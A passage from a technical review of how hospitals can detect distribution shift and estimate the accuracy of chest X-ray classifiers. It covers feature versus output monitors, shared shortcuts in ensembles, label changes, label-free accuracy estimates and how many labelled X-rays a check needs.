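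$$v_{\text{null}} = v - W^\top (WW^\top)^{+} W v$$

The sign $+$ denotes a generalised inverse, and multiplying both sides by $W$ gives zero on the right. Adding this direction to the features at three strengths in each classifier produced the six trials mentioned earlier. The feature monitor flagged all six, and the output monitor flagged none. Many of the ordinary image alterations produced MMD values as large or larger, so the size of the change does not explain this result.

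Real images are unlikely to change so neatly, but the altered images came fairly close. In a typical condition, about 87% of the movement in the features, measured by squared distance, had no effect on the five logits.

The feature monitor can also miss changes. It raised no alarm in six tests in which the team moved the features in a direction that the compression to 64 numbers discards. In two newer networks, it also missed changes that affected the outputs. The team shifted all five logits by the same amount, at three strengths in each network. The output monitor flagged all four of the larger shifts, which also made the predicted probabilities less accurate, but the feature monitor flagged none of the six shifts. So even in the laboratory, a feature monitor can miss a harmful change as well as raise an alarm for a harmless one.

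### Predicting the size of the harm

Badea and colleagues next asked whether the size of a signal predicts how much accuracy is lost. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A probability of 0.9 for a disease that is present adds 0.01 to the sum, and a probability of 0.6 adds 0.16.

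They fitted a simple formula linking each signal to the harm, using nine kinds of alteration and one classifier. They then predicted the harm from the tenth kind in the other classifier. The table gives the prediction error divided by the error from always guessing the average harm from the nine kinds, so a value below 1 means the signal helped.

| Signal | Error for Brier score | Error for AUROC |
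|---|---|---|
| Shift in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| Shift in average logits | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Shift in average features | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| MMD on features | 1.11 | 0.57 |

The first three signals predicted the Brier score significantly better than guessing, and the feature signals did not. The order reversed for AUROC, where MMD on features did best and the shift in average probabilities did much worse than guessing.

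To see how this reversal can happen, suppose three healthy patients have predicted probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and a sick one has 0.6. If every probability rises by 0.2, the Brier score worsens from 0.055 to 0.095, but the AUROC remains 1 because the order is the same. If the 0.2 and the 0.6 swap places, the average probability does not change, but the AUROC falls to 0.67. Monitoring the average can therefore detect a general rise or fall in the outputs but miss a change in their ranking.

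Outputs can still help predict a loss of AUROC. MMD, which compares whole distributions instead of just averages, did almost as well on the outputs as on the features. The shift in average probabilities also tended to be larger where AUROC fell more, but it failed mainly at predicting the size of the fall.

The features' success calls for similar caution. Badea and colleagues split the average movement of the features into the part that affects the five logits and the part that cannot. The second part predicted the loss of AUROC slightly better than the first, even though it could not have caused that loss. Stronger blur or noise probably increases both parts, so either can indicate how badly an image is damaged. A new scanner may move the features a long way without damaging the image, and a formula fitted to blur and noise would then predict a loss of AUROC that does not occur.

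The classifiers were also weak, with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714 on the NIH images, below the minimum of 0.75 that the team had set beforehand. The two newer networks reached 0.765 and 0.772 and gave the same result for changes in the null space, so that finding does not depend on a poor classifier, though the ranking of signals might.

Both groups of images in the alarm test came from the NIH, so the test did not include a move between hospitals. The classifiers came from Stanford and Boston, but their move to NIH images was complete before monitoring began. The conditions had no dates, and the study did not measure detection delay.

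### The missing test

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images from two NHS trusts in Britain. They could not analyse the images or outputs from one trust because the software had deleted the monitoring data after 30 days. At the other, the monitor flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, many because of poor positioning, implanted devices or artefacts, and the products' outputs were stable for most findings. Luis and colleagues conclude that the system can work as an early warning, but they did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so they could not show that any signal came before a loss of accuracy.

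The timing evidence from real hospitals therefore rests on one event, the pandemic. It shows that a monitor can detect a large change within weeks, but not whether it can do so before accuracy changes. None of these studies had confirmed diagnoses from before and after a dated scanner replacement or a move to another hospital. They also tested batches of images, so it is unknown whether the softmax confidence, ensemble disagreement or feature distance of individual X-rays would have given an earlier warning.

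## Why do near shifts go undetected?

A detector's score can change with a new scanner and still be nearly useless for identifying individual X-rays from it, because patients at the training hospital already differ so much from one another. This problem affects every detector that scores one image at a time. Other causes affect only some detectors. The classifier's confidence may not fall, a feature distance may give little weight to the features that changed, or the networks in an ensemble may all make the same mistake. All of these detectors can miss a change in labelling rules.

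### Overlapping scores

Suppose a detector's score follows a bell curve at the training hospital, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At a new site the curve keeps its shape but moves up by 0.3. Let $X$ be the score of a random familiar image and $Y$ the score of a random new one. The AUROC for shift detection is the probability that $Y$ exceeds $X$. The difference $Y-X$ also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0.3 and a variance of $1+1=2$, so

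$$\text{AUROC} = P(Y-X>0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.212) \approx 0.58$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

A threshold with 5% false alarms lies at 1.645, which is 1.345 above the new mean of 0.3. A new image exceeds it with probability $1-\Phi(1.345)$, or about 9%, so a department that takes 200 chest X-rays a day would get about 18 flags a day instead of 10. To catch half of the new images, the department would have to lower the threshold to 0.3, which would also flag 38% of familiar ones.

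Averaging makes the same small change easy to see. The difference between the means of two batches of 200 images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}} = 0.1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 3$$

If nothing had changed, a gap of at least 3 standard errors in either direction would occur about three times in a thousand. When the shift is real, the gap averages 3 standard errors but varies between batches, so a test at the usual 5% level would miss the change in about 15% of them. Still, one day's images are usually enough to detect a shift that is almost invisible in any single X-ray.

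The arithmetic holds if the scores follow bell curves, but the size of a real shift has to be measured. Anthony and Kamnitsas got an AUROC of 0.584 when they used the maximum class probability to detect pacemakers, which corresponds to a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in this model. Zamzmi and colleagues' results for NIH and PadChest images imply an AUROC of about 0.84, or a shift of 1.4 standard deviations. Some changes of hospital are therefore easier to detect, although differences in file processing may inflate the gap between public datasets.

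Feature distances can also miss a shift because they add up many features that haven't changed. With 1,024 features that follow the assumed bell curves, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar image averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times 1024}\approx 45$. If a new scanner moves one independent feature by three standard deviations, it adds $3^2=9$ to the average squared distance, only a fifth of that spread. The AUROC is then about 0.56, whereas a detector that used only the affected feature would reach 0.98. These AUROCs are inferred from the model, and the unchanged features can't fully explain poor results, because Berger and colleagues, whose disease classes overlapped in the features, gained nothing by reducing the number of features.

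### Confidence that does not fall

Confidence scores rely on the classifier becoming less certain about unusual images. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this assumption directly in 2024, though on skin photographs and breast ultrasound images rather than chest X-rays. Of the skin photographs, 1,403 had no ruler and 250 had one. Of the ultrasound images, 552 had no written annotations and 228 had them. Neither rulers nor annotations help with the diagnosis. The researchers trained two network designs five times each on 90% of the clean images, meaning those without rulers or annotations. They then compared 16 scores on the remaining clean images and the images with rulers or annotations.

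The table gives AUROCs for one of the designs, a ResNet18. "Object" refers to distinguishing images with the object from clean ones, and "errors" refers to distinguishing wrong diagnoses from correct ones.

| Score | Ruler: object | Ruler: errors | Annotation: object | Annotation: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.499 | 0.642 | 0.560 | 0.664 |
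| Energy | 0.485 | 0.636 | 0.576 | 0.698 |
| Mahalanobis distance, early layer | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.807 | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.539 |

Even an ensemble's confidence was close to chance at detecting the objects. The feature distances detected them much better, but were little better than chance at finding errors in the ultrasound images.

Some images containing objects produced predictions as confident as those for familiar images, and covering the object could change the predicted diagnosis. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that the object may happen to resemble a pattern linked to a diagnosis. They also cite a theoretical result that common networks become very confident on images far from the training data, but that should matter less for near shifts.

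The researchers then used the scores to discard doubtful predictions. Filtering by maximum class probability made the remaining diagnoses more accurate but hardly reduced the share of images with objects. Among the remaining images with objects, a larger share of diagnoses were correct only because of the object. Such a diagnosis counts as a success in a test of failure detection, but it could become an error at a hospital where the object has no link to the disease. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed more of the images with objects, but the remaining predictions could be less accurate than the original set. They recommend using both filters, which discards more predictions.

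For chest X-rays, the evidence is less direct. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 dataset and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured confidence as the distance between a finding's logit and its cut-off. When their DenseNet-121 called a finding present, this distance was a mediocre guide to whether the call was right, with an AUROC of 0.646 on NIH images, 0.607 at Stanford and 0.685 in Hanoi.

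Their results also suggest how a classifier could miss a disease at a new hospital while appearing more certain of its answer. At the NIH cut-off, the DenseNet detected 42.4% of oedema cases at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still did well at ranking patients with oedema above those without it. Suppose the cut-off is a logit of 0 and a patient with oedema would score 1 on the old scanner but −2 on the new one. The correct "yes" would become a wrong "no" twice as far from the cut-off, so the classifier would appear more certain. This mechanism is an inference, because the study did not follow the same patients between hospitals.

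A detector that flags only low confidence will miss such a change, but a batch test that compares all the outputs may catch it because it responds to shifts in either direction. This may be why the output-based test on PadChest detected a new mix of scanners. Other signals may also catch some confident errors. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) reports that Monte Carlo dropout did so in a chest X-ray classifier for eight findings.

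### Objects that look unlike the target

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that detectors, including those that use feature distances, often miss an unusual object if it looks unlike the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

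Most of the evidence comes from skin photographs. Researchers trained networks to classify skin growths, which are usually reddish, as malignant or benign, then tested 40 detectors on photographs with ink marks or colour charts. The table gives the shift-detection AUROC for ink marks with four of the detection scores, each at its best setting.

| Score | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|
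| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.636 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.857 | 0.701 |
| Maximum class probability | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.731 | 0.724 |

Across the ink and chart tests, feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the colour was unlike the growth's, and confidence-based detectors lost 1.5. The drop also appeared when the charts were digitally recoloured, so it wasn't due only to differences between the photographs. On ink unlike the growth in colour, the ensemble did better than the Mahalanobis distance, the reverse of the result for rulers. A hospital therefore can't assume that feature distances are always better at detecting unusual images.

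Diagnostic accuracy was also lower under these missed shifts, by about 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink, compared with clean photographs.

On chest X-rays, Anthony and colleagues tested only artificial objects. They trained a cardiomegaly classifier on CheXpert images without medical devices and added a small square, covering 1% of the image, at a random position. The heart looks bright on an X-ray, and the Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, by about 6% in AUROC. When the researchers darkened the heart in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect, by about 4%. The reversal is good evidence that the target's appearance affects detection, but the effect was modest.

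One proposed explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance discounts features that already vary a lot. In the networks trained on skin images, differences in ink colour tended to lie along high-variance directions in the feature space. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors, but varying the colours during training had inconsistent effects.

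A scanner change could escape notice in the same way. If the training hospital's images already vary widely in contrast, a new machine with unusual contrast may add little to the distance. No experiment in the paper tests this. The researchers deliberately studied objects that the image file doesn't record, and they contrast these with a new device or site, which the file does record.

A network's training task also affects the information its features retain. In fetal ultrasound, *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) compared eight uncertainty methods on networks trained for four different tasks. When the new images came from scanners of clearly different quality, the methods worked far better on a network trained to recognise scanners than on the others. This agrees with the PadChest result that a pneumonia classifier's own features were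 a poor choice for monitoring.

### Ensembles that share a shortcut

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its networks disagree or their confidence drops. Suppose each of five networks is wrong on 20% of a new hospital's images. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on about 0.03% of images. If they had all learned the same misleading rule, they could all be wrong on the same 20% without disagreeing.

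*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a plausible rule of this kind. Many patients with pneumothorax have a thin chest drain in their X-rays because doctors have already treated them. A network can learn to look for the drain instead of the collapsed lung. If a hospital runs the classifier before treatment, every network in the ensemble could find no drain and confidently report no pneumothorax in patients who have one.

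Separately trained networks can choose the same shortcut. The best demonstration uses artificial images. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of small pictures, always matching a handwritten zero with a car and a one with a truck. A network could learn the label from either half, and a GoogLeNet trained only on the vehicles was right 95.4% of the time. But all four network designs they trained on the joined images, including a DenseNet-121, relied entirely on the digit. When the researchers shuffled the vehicles, the outputs barely changed. Ensembles also ignored the harder feature. Shah and colleagues warn that detectors based on logits or softmax probabilities may fail for this reason.

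Lee and colleagues found something similar in more realistic images. In their training set, water birds appeared only against water and land birds only against land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, an ensemble of two ordinary networks was right 34.8% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Using some labelled test images to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so neither had learned much about the birds. The researchers then trained one network with two outputs that had to fit the training labels but make independent predictions on unlabelled test images. The better output was right 82.4% of the time. A developer using this method would need images from the new hospital and diagnoses for a few of them.

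Networks that share a shortcut don't always agree. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) sorted handwritten digits into three classes and gave each class its own background colour. They trained ensembles of three networks and tested them on zeros, which belonged to none of the classes and had no added colour. When the colour was a strong enough clue in training, the networks gave confident but conflicting answers for most of the zeros. With a subtler clue, one coloured pixel in every training image, the networks disagreed at first but began to agree again later in training.

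This may differ from the chest drain case because a digit without colour doesn't indicate any of the three classes, so each network has to guess. An X-ray without a drain suggests "no pneumothorax", so all the networks may give the same answer. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in an ensemble can all rely on the same shortcut and therefore not disagree.

Random variation in training can also make networks fail differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that networks differing only in their random seed could behave differently in stress tests, despite similar accuracy on familiar data. Its case studies include medical imaging. In chest X-rays, Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the same data with different seeds and measured their agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1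 for complete agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, so the networks mostly agreed, but not always.

Some networks trained on different datasets agreed closely on a finding but scored badly against the labels. The networks may have made the same mistake, or the labels may be wrong, since two networks that are both right will also agree.

A developer could measure the problem directly with average wrong agreement, which *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines as how often two networks give the same wrong answer, averaged over all pairs of networks and all images. For the five networks above, it would be 4% with independent errors and 20% with identical ones. Calculating it requires correct diagnoses from the new hospital. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025)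 studies an ensemble trained on chest X-rays from one institution and leaves tests on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR for future work. Shared shortcuts have therefore been shown to cause ensemble failure on artificial tasks, and they likely cause it at new hospitals too, but that effect has not been measured.

Ensembles can still make probabilities more realistic. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, including one with a shift between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They conclude that ensembling improves calibration on both familiar and shifted data, although better calibration alone doesn't catch more errors.

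### A change that is not in the images

Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners and similar patients. Out of every 1,000 chest X-rays at each hospital, 100 show the same kind of hazy patch. Radiologists at the first hospital call a patch "pneumonia" unless something else explains it, so 80 of those 100 reports contain the word. Radiologists at the second hospital write "opacity" until a laboratory test confirms an infection, so only 30 of the 100 reports contain "pneumonia". A classifier trained at the first hospital gives every image with a patch a 0.8 probability of pneumonia and every other image a probability near 0.

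The classifier flags 100 images at each hospital. According to the reports, 80 flags are correct at the first hospital and only 30 at the second. The image distribution $P(x)$ is the same at both, and only $P(y|x)$, the distribution of labels given an image, differs. Any score $s(x)$ that depends only on the image and a fixed classifier therefore has the same distribution at both hospitals. This applies to softmax confidence, ensemble disagreement and feature distance, and to batch tests on any of them. Their AUROC for detecting the change is exactly 0.5, and collecting more images doesn't help.

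That limit follows from the definitions. It is less clear how often labels change while the images stay the same, because hospitals usually differ in both. Cohen and colleagues regard labels as the main problem. They suspect that better text-mining software may not solve it, because radiologists disagree about findings and about what belongs in a report. They suggest treating an output as "NIH pneumonia" rather than as pneumonia in general. The Veterans Affairs study isolated the effect by changing only the labelling software.

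Different labels can also make a classifier look better at a new hospital. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the DenseNet's average diagnostic AUROC over ten findings rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The NIH labels came from text mining, while five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, and the researchers think the cleaner labels may explain the rise. An alarm that the images had changed would have been correct even though the measured AUROC rose.

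### Should a detector flag a new scanner at all?

A good classifier should work on any ordinary scanner, so one might argue that a detector should not flag one. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make a related argument in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They point out that many researchers say they want to catch a classifier's errors but then test whether a score can recognise unfamiliar data. When only an image's appearance has changed, they add, whether it counts as an outlier is largely subjective. They would instead judge a score by how many errors remain among the predictions it accepts.

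Suppose a new scanner takes 200 X-rays a day and a perfect shift detector flags all of them. If the classifier is right about 180, most of the flags are a nuisance. If it is right about only 120, the hospital has a serious problem. The detector can't distinguish the two situations because it flags the same 200 images in both.

The choice of goal also changes which score looks best. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images. With the same vision transformer, the average error rate among accepted predictions (the AURC) was 6.3% for the maximum softmax probability and 9.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. In their wider comparison, the Mahalanobis distance and other scores designed for shift detection did best on very unfamiliar images, but the softmax probability usually did better when the classes stayed the same and only the images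 changed.

The argument for keeping shift detection is that error detection is also unreliable at a new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues tried to improve error detection with heatmaps, which show the parts of an X-ray that influenced a prediction. After allowing for confidence, the DenseNet's flags were slightly more likely to be wrong at the NIH when the heatmap was concentrated on the chest, but more likely to be right in Hanoi. A detector that had learned the NIH pattern therefore did worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone. Confidence helped somewhat in Hanoi, but even among the more confident half of the DenseNet's flags, 42.1% were false, compared with 56.6% of all its flags.

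Anthony and Kamnitsas add that a correct diagnosis is not always a reason to trust a classifier, since some diagnoses were correct only because of a ruler or an annotation in the image. An alarm for unfamiliar images can reveal that a classifier is working under conditions it was never tested in, even when its answers still look right.

Much of the dispute is resolved if a hospital treats a new scanner as one event rather than as hundreds of suspicious X-rays a day. If the developer has already shown that the classifier works on that scanner, the hospital has little reason to flag its images. If not, a single alarm for the batch is useful because it prompts staff to check the classifier's accuracy. Rejecting every image from the scanner would discard many correct diagnoses, and a per-image detector would often miss those images anyway because the scores overlap.

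## What can a hospital check before relying on the classifier?

An alarm is a reason to check the classifier's accuracy, but confirmed diagnoses take time to arrive. Until then, a hospital can estimate accuracy from the classifier's own scores or measure it on a sample of local X-rays labelled by radiologists. It can also use the information in the image file, or a pair of filters, to keep some images from reaching the classifier. The labelled sample is the most dependable of these checks, but it takes more X-rays than one might expect.

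### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of the classifier's accuracy is its **average confidence**. For a given finding, the classifier's confidence on an image is the predicted probability if it calls the finding present, and one minus that probability if it calls the finding absent. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the average confidence over many images matches the accuracy.

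Two other methods start from labelled images at the training hospital. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) proposed a **learned threshold** in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. This is a confidence level set so that the share of labelled images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those images. The share of the new hospital's images above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy there. The **difference of confidences** method subtracts the drop in average confidence at the new hospital from the accuracy at the training hospital.

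Suppose a classifier has confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.84 on five X-rays from the training hospital and gets four of them right. Its average confidence is 93% and its accuracy is 80%. A threshold of 0.87 matches that accuracy, because four of the five confidences are above it. On five X-rays from a new hospital, the confidences are 0.98, 0.96, 0.86, 0.82 and 0.78. The estimated accuracy there is 88% using average confidence, 75% using the difference of confidences and 40% using the learned threshold. Having only five images exaggerates the spread, but the hospital can't tell from the scores which estimate is right.

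Average confidence gives a wrong estimate of accuracy if the probabilities are no longer calibrated at the new hospital. The difference of confidences fails if accuracy does not fall by the same amount as confidence, and the learned threshold fails if the share of images above it no longer matches the share of correct answers. All three overestimate accuracy if a new scanner turns a correct "yes" into a confident "no", because confidence then rises while accuracy falls.

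Estimating a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data always requires some assumption about how the new data differ from the old. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, the task is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most methods assume the link between images and labels stays the same. If only the labelling rules change, the estimate will not change, even though the classifier's accuracy may.

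### How far off are the estimates?

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on chest X-rays in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They trained a separate classifier for each of three findings (pleural effusion, cardiomegaly and pneumothorax) on each of three datasets (CheXpert, PadChest and ChestX-ray14), then estimated how well each of the nine classifiers would do on the other two datasets.

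Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects a rare disease. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, a classifier that always answers "no" is 98% accurate. The team estimated the whole confusion matrix, which counts true and false positives and true and false negatives. They set one threshold for the images the classifier flags and another for those it clears, which gives an estimate of how many flags and how many clearances are correct. If a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 images and an estimated 60% of the flags are right, there are 60 true positives and 40 false ones. If an estimated 98% of the 900 clearances are right, the classifier has missed 18 cases. It has then found 60 of 78 cases, a sensitivity of 77%.

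The table shows the average error of the estimates at the new hospitals. "Split" marks the versions that treat flagged and cleared images separately.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | AUROC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.064 | 0.124 | 0.103 | 0.476 | 0.079 |
| Learned threshold | 0.064 | 0.160 | 0.073 | 0.236 | 0.052 |
| Learned threshold, split | 0.028 | 0.105 | 0.031 | 0.148 | 0.074 |
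| Difference of confidences | 0.068 | 0.146 | 0.075 | 0.192 | 0.064 |
| Difference of confidences, split | 0.036 | 0.188 | 0.035 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

The split threshold did best overall. Its error was 0.028 for accuracy, but its estimates of sensitivity were off by more than 0.10 on average. A small error in estimating how many clearances are right can cause a large error in estimated sensitivity. In the example above, if 96% of the clearances are right instead of 98%, accuracy drops only from 94.2% to 92.4%, while sensitivity drops from 77% to 63%.

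The AUROC errors, between 0.05 and 0.12, are about as large as many of the losses between hospitals that Pooch and colleagues measured. The split threshold's AUROC error was only 0.005 on held-out images from the training hospital, so a good result there shows little about how well the method will work at other hospitals.

All the methods performed poorly when Flühmann and colleagues changed only how common effusion was, from 38% of images to anything between 5% and 95%. To illustrate why, suppose a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Its precision is 71% when 38% of patients have the disease, but 17% when 5% do. Suppose also that precision is estimated as the share of flags above the learned threshold, and that 80% of correct flags and 49% of false flags lie above it. The estimate is then correct when 38% of patients have the disease, but when 5% do, it is 54% instead of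 17%.

Evidence on a change of scanner comes from mammography. In *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*, Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rate breast density on images from one type of scanner. Accuracy was 70% on that type and 58%, 68% and 51% on three others. Without calibration, accuracy estimates from the learned threshold were off by 22 to 32 percentage points. After temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a fitted constant, they were off by 4.8, 3.2 and 5.6 points. Estimates that close can reveal the losses of 12 and 19 points, but not the loss of 2. At an outside institution, where accuracy was 52%, the error was 9.6 points. Temperature scaling may not help as much on chest X-rays, since Flühmann and colleagues found no consistent benefit from it.

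Newer methods have reduced the errors but not eliminated them. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate correction for each class and tested it on everyday photographs and skin images. The average error in estimated sensitivity across four methods fell from 20 to 15 percentage points. Predicting the error on each image seems even harder. Badea and colleagues trained a model to predict the size of a chest X-ray classifier's error on each image from the classifier's outputs, but the model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation.

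### Counting distant images as wrong

Confidence-based estimates tend to be too optimistic under real shifts. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this with a feature distance. They measure each new image's average distance to its 25 nearest training images and set a limit that 99% of held-out familiar images fall within. An image counts as correctly classified only if its confidence is above the learned threshold $t$ and its distance $d_i$ is within the limit $\tau$:

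$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of images with } s_i > t \text{ and } d_i < \tau}{n}$$

Here $s_i$ is the confidence in image $i$ and $n$ is the number of new images. On tissue slides from new sites, the distance check cut the average error from 2.7 to 1.3 percentage points in one task and from 6.9 to 4.9 in another. For networks trained on photographs and tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches, the error fell from 46 to 26 points, still far too large to be useful. For animal pictures from new camera locations, the error rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.9 points. In that test, some species were missing from the held-out images used to set the limit.

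None of the tests used chest X-rays. A new scanner could expose the method's main weakness, which is that the check can only lower an accuracy estimate. If a new machine pushes 60% of X-rays beyond the limit, the estimated accuracy cannot exceed 40%, even if every diagnosis is right. Roschewitz and Glocker argue that a low estimate that triggers an audit is better than false reassurance. That is reasonable for an occasional audit, but a hospital that gets a low estimate from every harmless new scanner will soon stop acting on low estimates.

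### Choosing between six models

A hospital that has yet to choose a classifier may only need to know which candidate will do best. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six foundation models, large networks pretrained on images and text, by how well they would detect pneumonia on PadChest. The labelled images came from MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 or CheXpert. The method works as follows:

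1. Sort the new X-rays into groups by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia.
2. Pretend that everyone in a group is healthy, and train a small classifier to separate the group from known pneumonia cases at the original hospital.
3. Pretend instead that everyone in the group has pneumonia, and train another against known healthy patients.
4. Test both on other labelled images from the original hospital. A large difference suggests that the group is nearly all healthy or nearly all ill, so the model has sorted the patients well.

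With a small classification layer trained on each model's features, the ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true one for all three source datasets. The measure is Spearman's correlation, where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For six models, swapping one neighbouring pair in the ranking gives a Spearman correlation of $1 - 12/210 = 0.943$, so the method swapped just one such pair each time. Part of the task was easy, though, because one of the six was a general-purpose model with no medical training, and it came last.

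Ranking the models by AUROC on held-out images from the original hospital did about as well as the label-free ranking, with correlations of 1.000, 0.829 and 0.943, and it needs no new method. The label-free ranking had a clearer advantage when labelled images were scarce. With 100 held-out NIH images, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for ranking by AUROC.

Larrea and colleagues also matched the share of pneumonia cases in PadChest to that of the source. They say the method does not require this step, which a hospital without labels could not do. The small classifiers in steps 2 and 3 could also learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, because they compare new X-rays with old ones. A ranking does not show how accurate each model is, so the best of six may still be too poor to use.

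### How many labelled X-rays are enough?

Measuring accuracy directly avoids all these assumptions about the shift, but the sample has to contain enough patients with the disease. Suppose the classifier correctly flags 90 of 100 diseased patients. The measured sensitivity is $\hat p = 0.9$, and the Wilson formula gives its 95% confidence interval, with $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

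If a classifier flags 90 of 100 patients who have the disease, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. If 5% of patients have the disease, finding 100 of them takes about 2,000 X-rays, or ten days' work for a department that takes 200 a day. The same sample would include about 1,900 patients without the disease, so a measured specificity of 90% would have an interval from 89% to 91%. A sample of only 200 X-rays would include about ten patients with the disease, and if the classifier flagged 9 of 10, the interval for sensitivity would be 60% to 98%.

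Reading fewer of the cleared X-rays does not help much. In the larger sample, the classifier flags 280 X-rays (90 correctly and 190 wrongly) and clears 1,720, including those of the ten missed patients. A radiologist could read all 280 flagged X-rays and a random tenth of the cleared ones. That tenth would contain one missed patient on average, who would count as ten in the estimate of sensitivity. About a third of such samples would contain none, and the estimated sensitivity would then be 100%.

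A hospital can get labels with less effort from its existing radiology reports. *A clinical validation of VinDr-CXR* (2021), an earlier account of the trial at Phu Tho, describes how software matched 6,585 classifier results with 6,687 radiology reports and obtained 6,285 labelled examinations. This large sample made the 95% interval for the F1 score narrow, from 0.635 to 0.671. But the interval covers only chance variation in the sample, not errors from reports that the software misread, which could matter more. Reports also omit cases that the radiologist overlooked, so they may make a classifier that misses the same ones look more accurate than it is.

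A sample collected to check one finding can't show how well the classifier detects another. At Stanford, Chapagai and colleagues found that one network's sensitivity for cardiomegaly fell from 40.9% to 13.6%, while another's sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 49.5% to 70.0%. Both networks used cut-offs chosen on NIH images. Checking a rare finding may require many more than 2,000 X-rays.

### Resetting the cut-off with local labels

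A hospital can also use local labels to choose a new cut-off if the original one doesn't work well there. It should test the new cut-off on different images from those used to choose it, because a cut-off fitted to a few patients will perform better on them than on new patients. *TRUST* (2026), a mammography study, chose the cut-off on 20% of the local images and tested it on the other 80%.

Nazim-E-Alam also kept the two groups separate, with 651 images from Bangladesh available for adjustment and 2,606 for testing. In the main test, recalibration with 163 labels gave a sensitivity of 88.3% and a specificity of 47.9%. Repeating the fit 200 times with different sets of 163 labels confirmed the gain in sensitivity, but specificity varied widely.

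The mix of patients probably explains much of that variation. Nearly three quarters of the children in the test images had pneumonia, so if the 163 had a similar mix, only about 44 of them were healthy. In an ordinary department where 5% of patients had pneumonia, a sample of 163 would include only about eight patients with pneumonia, so sensitivity would be the uncertain figure instead.

The classifier would also raise more false alarms where pneumonia is less common. According to PYCAD, it raised 14.1 per 100 examinations in Bangladesh. If only 5% of patients had pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 50. A department taking 200 X-rays a day would then get about 108 flags, of which nine would be correct. The local labels restored the classifier's ability to catch pneumonia, but it would still raise too many false alarms to be useful for screening.

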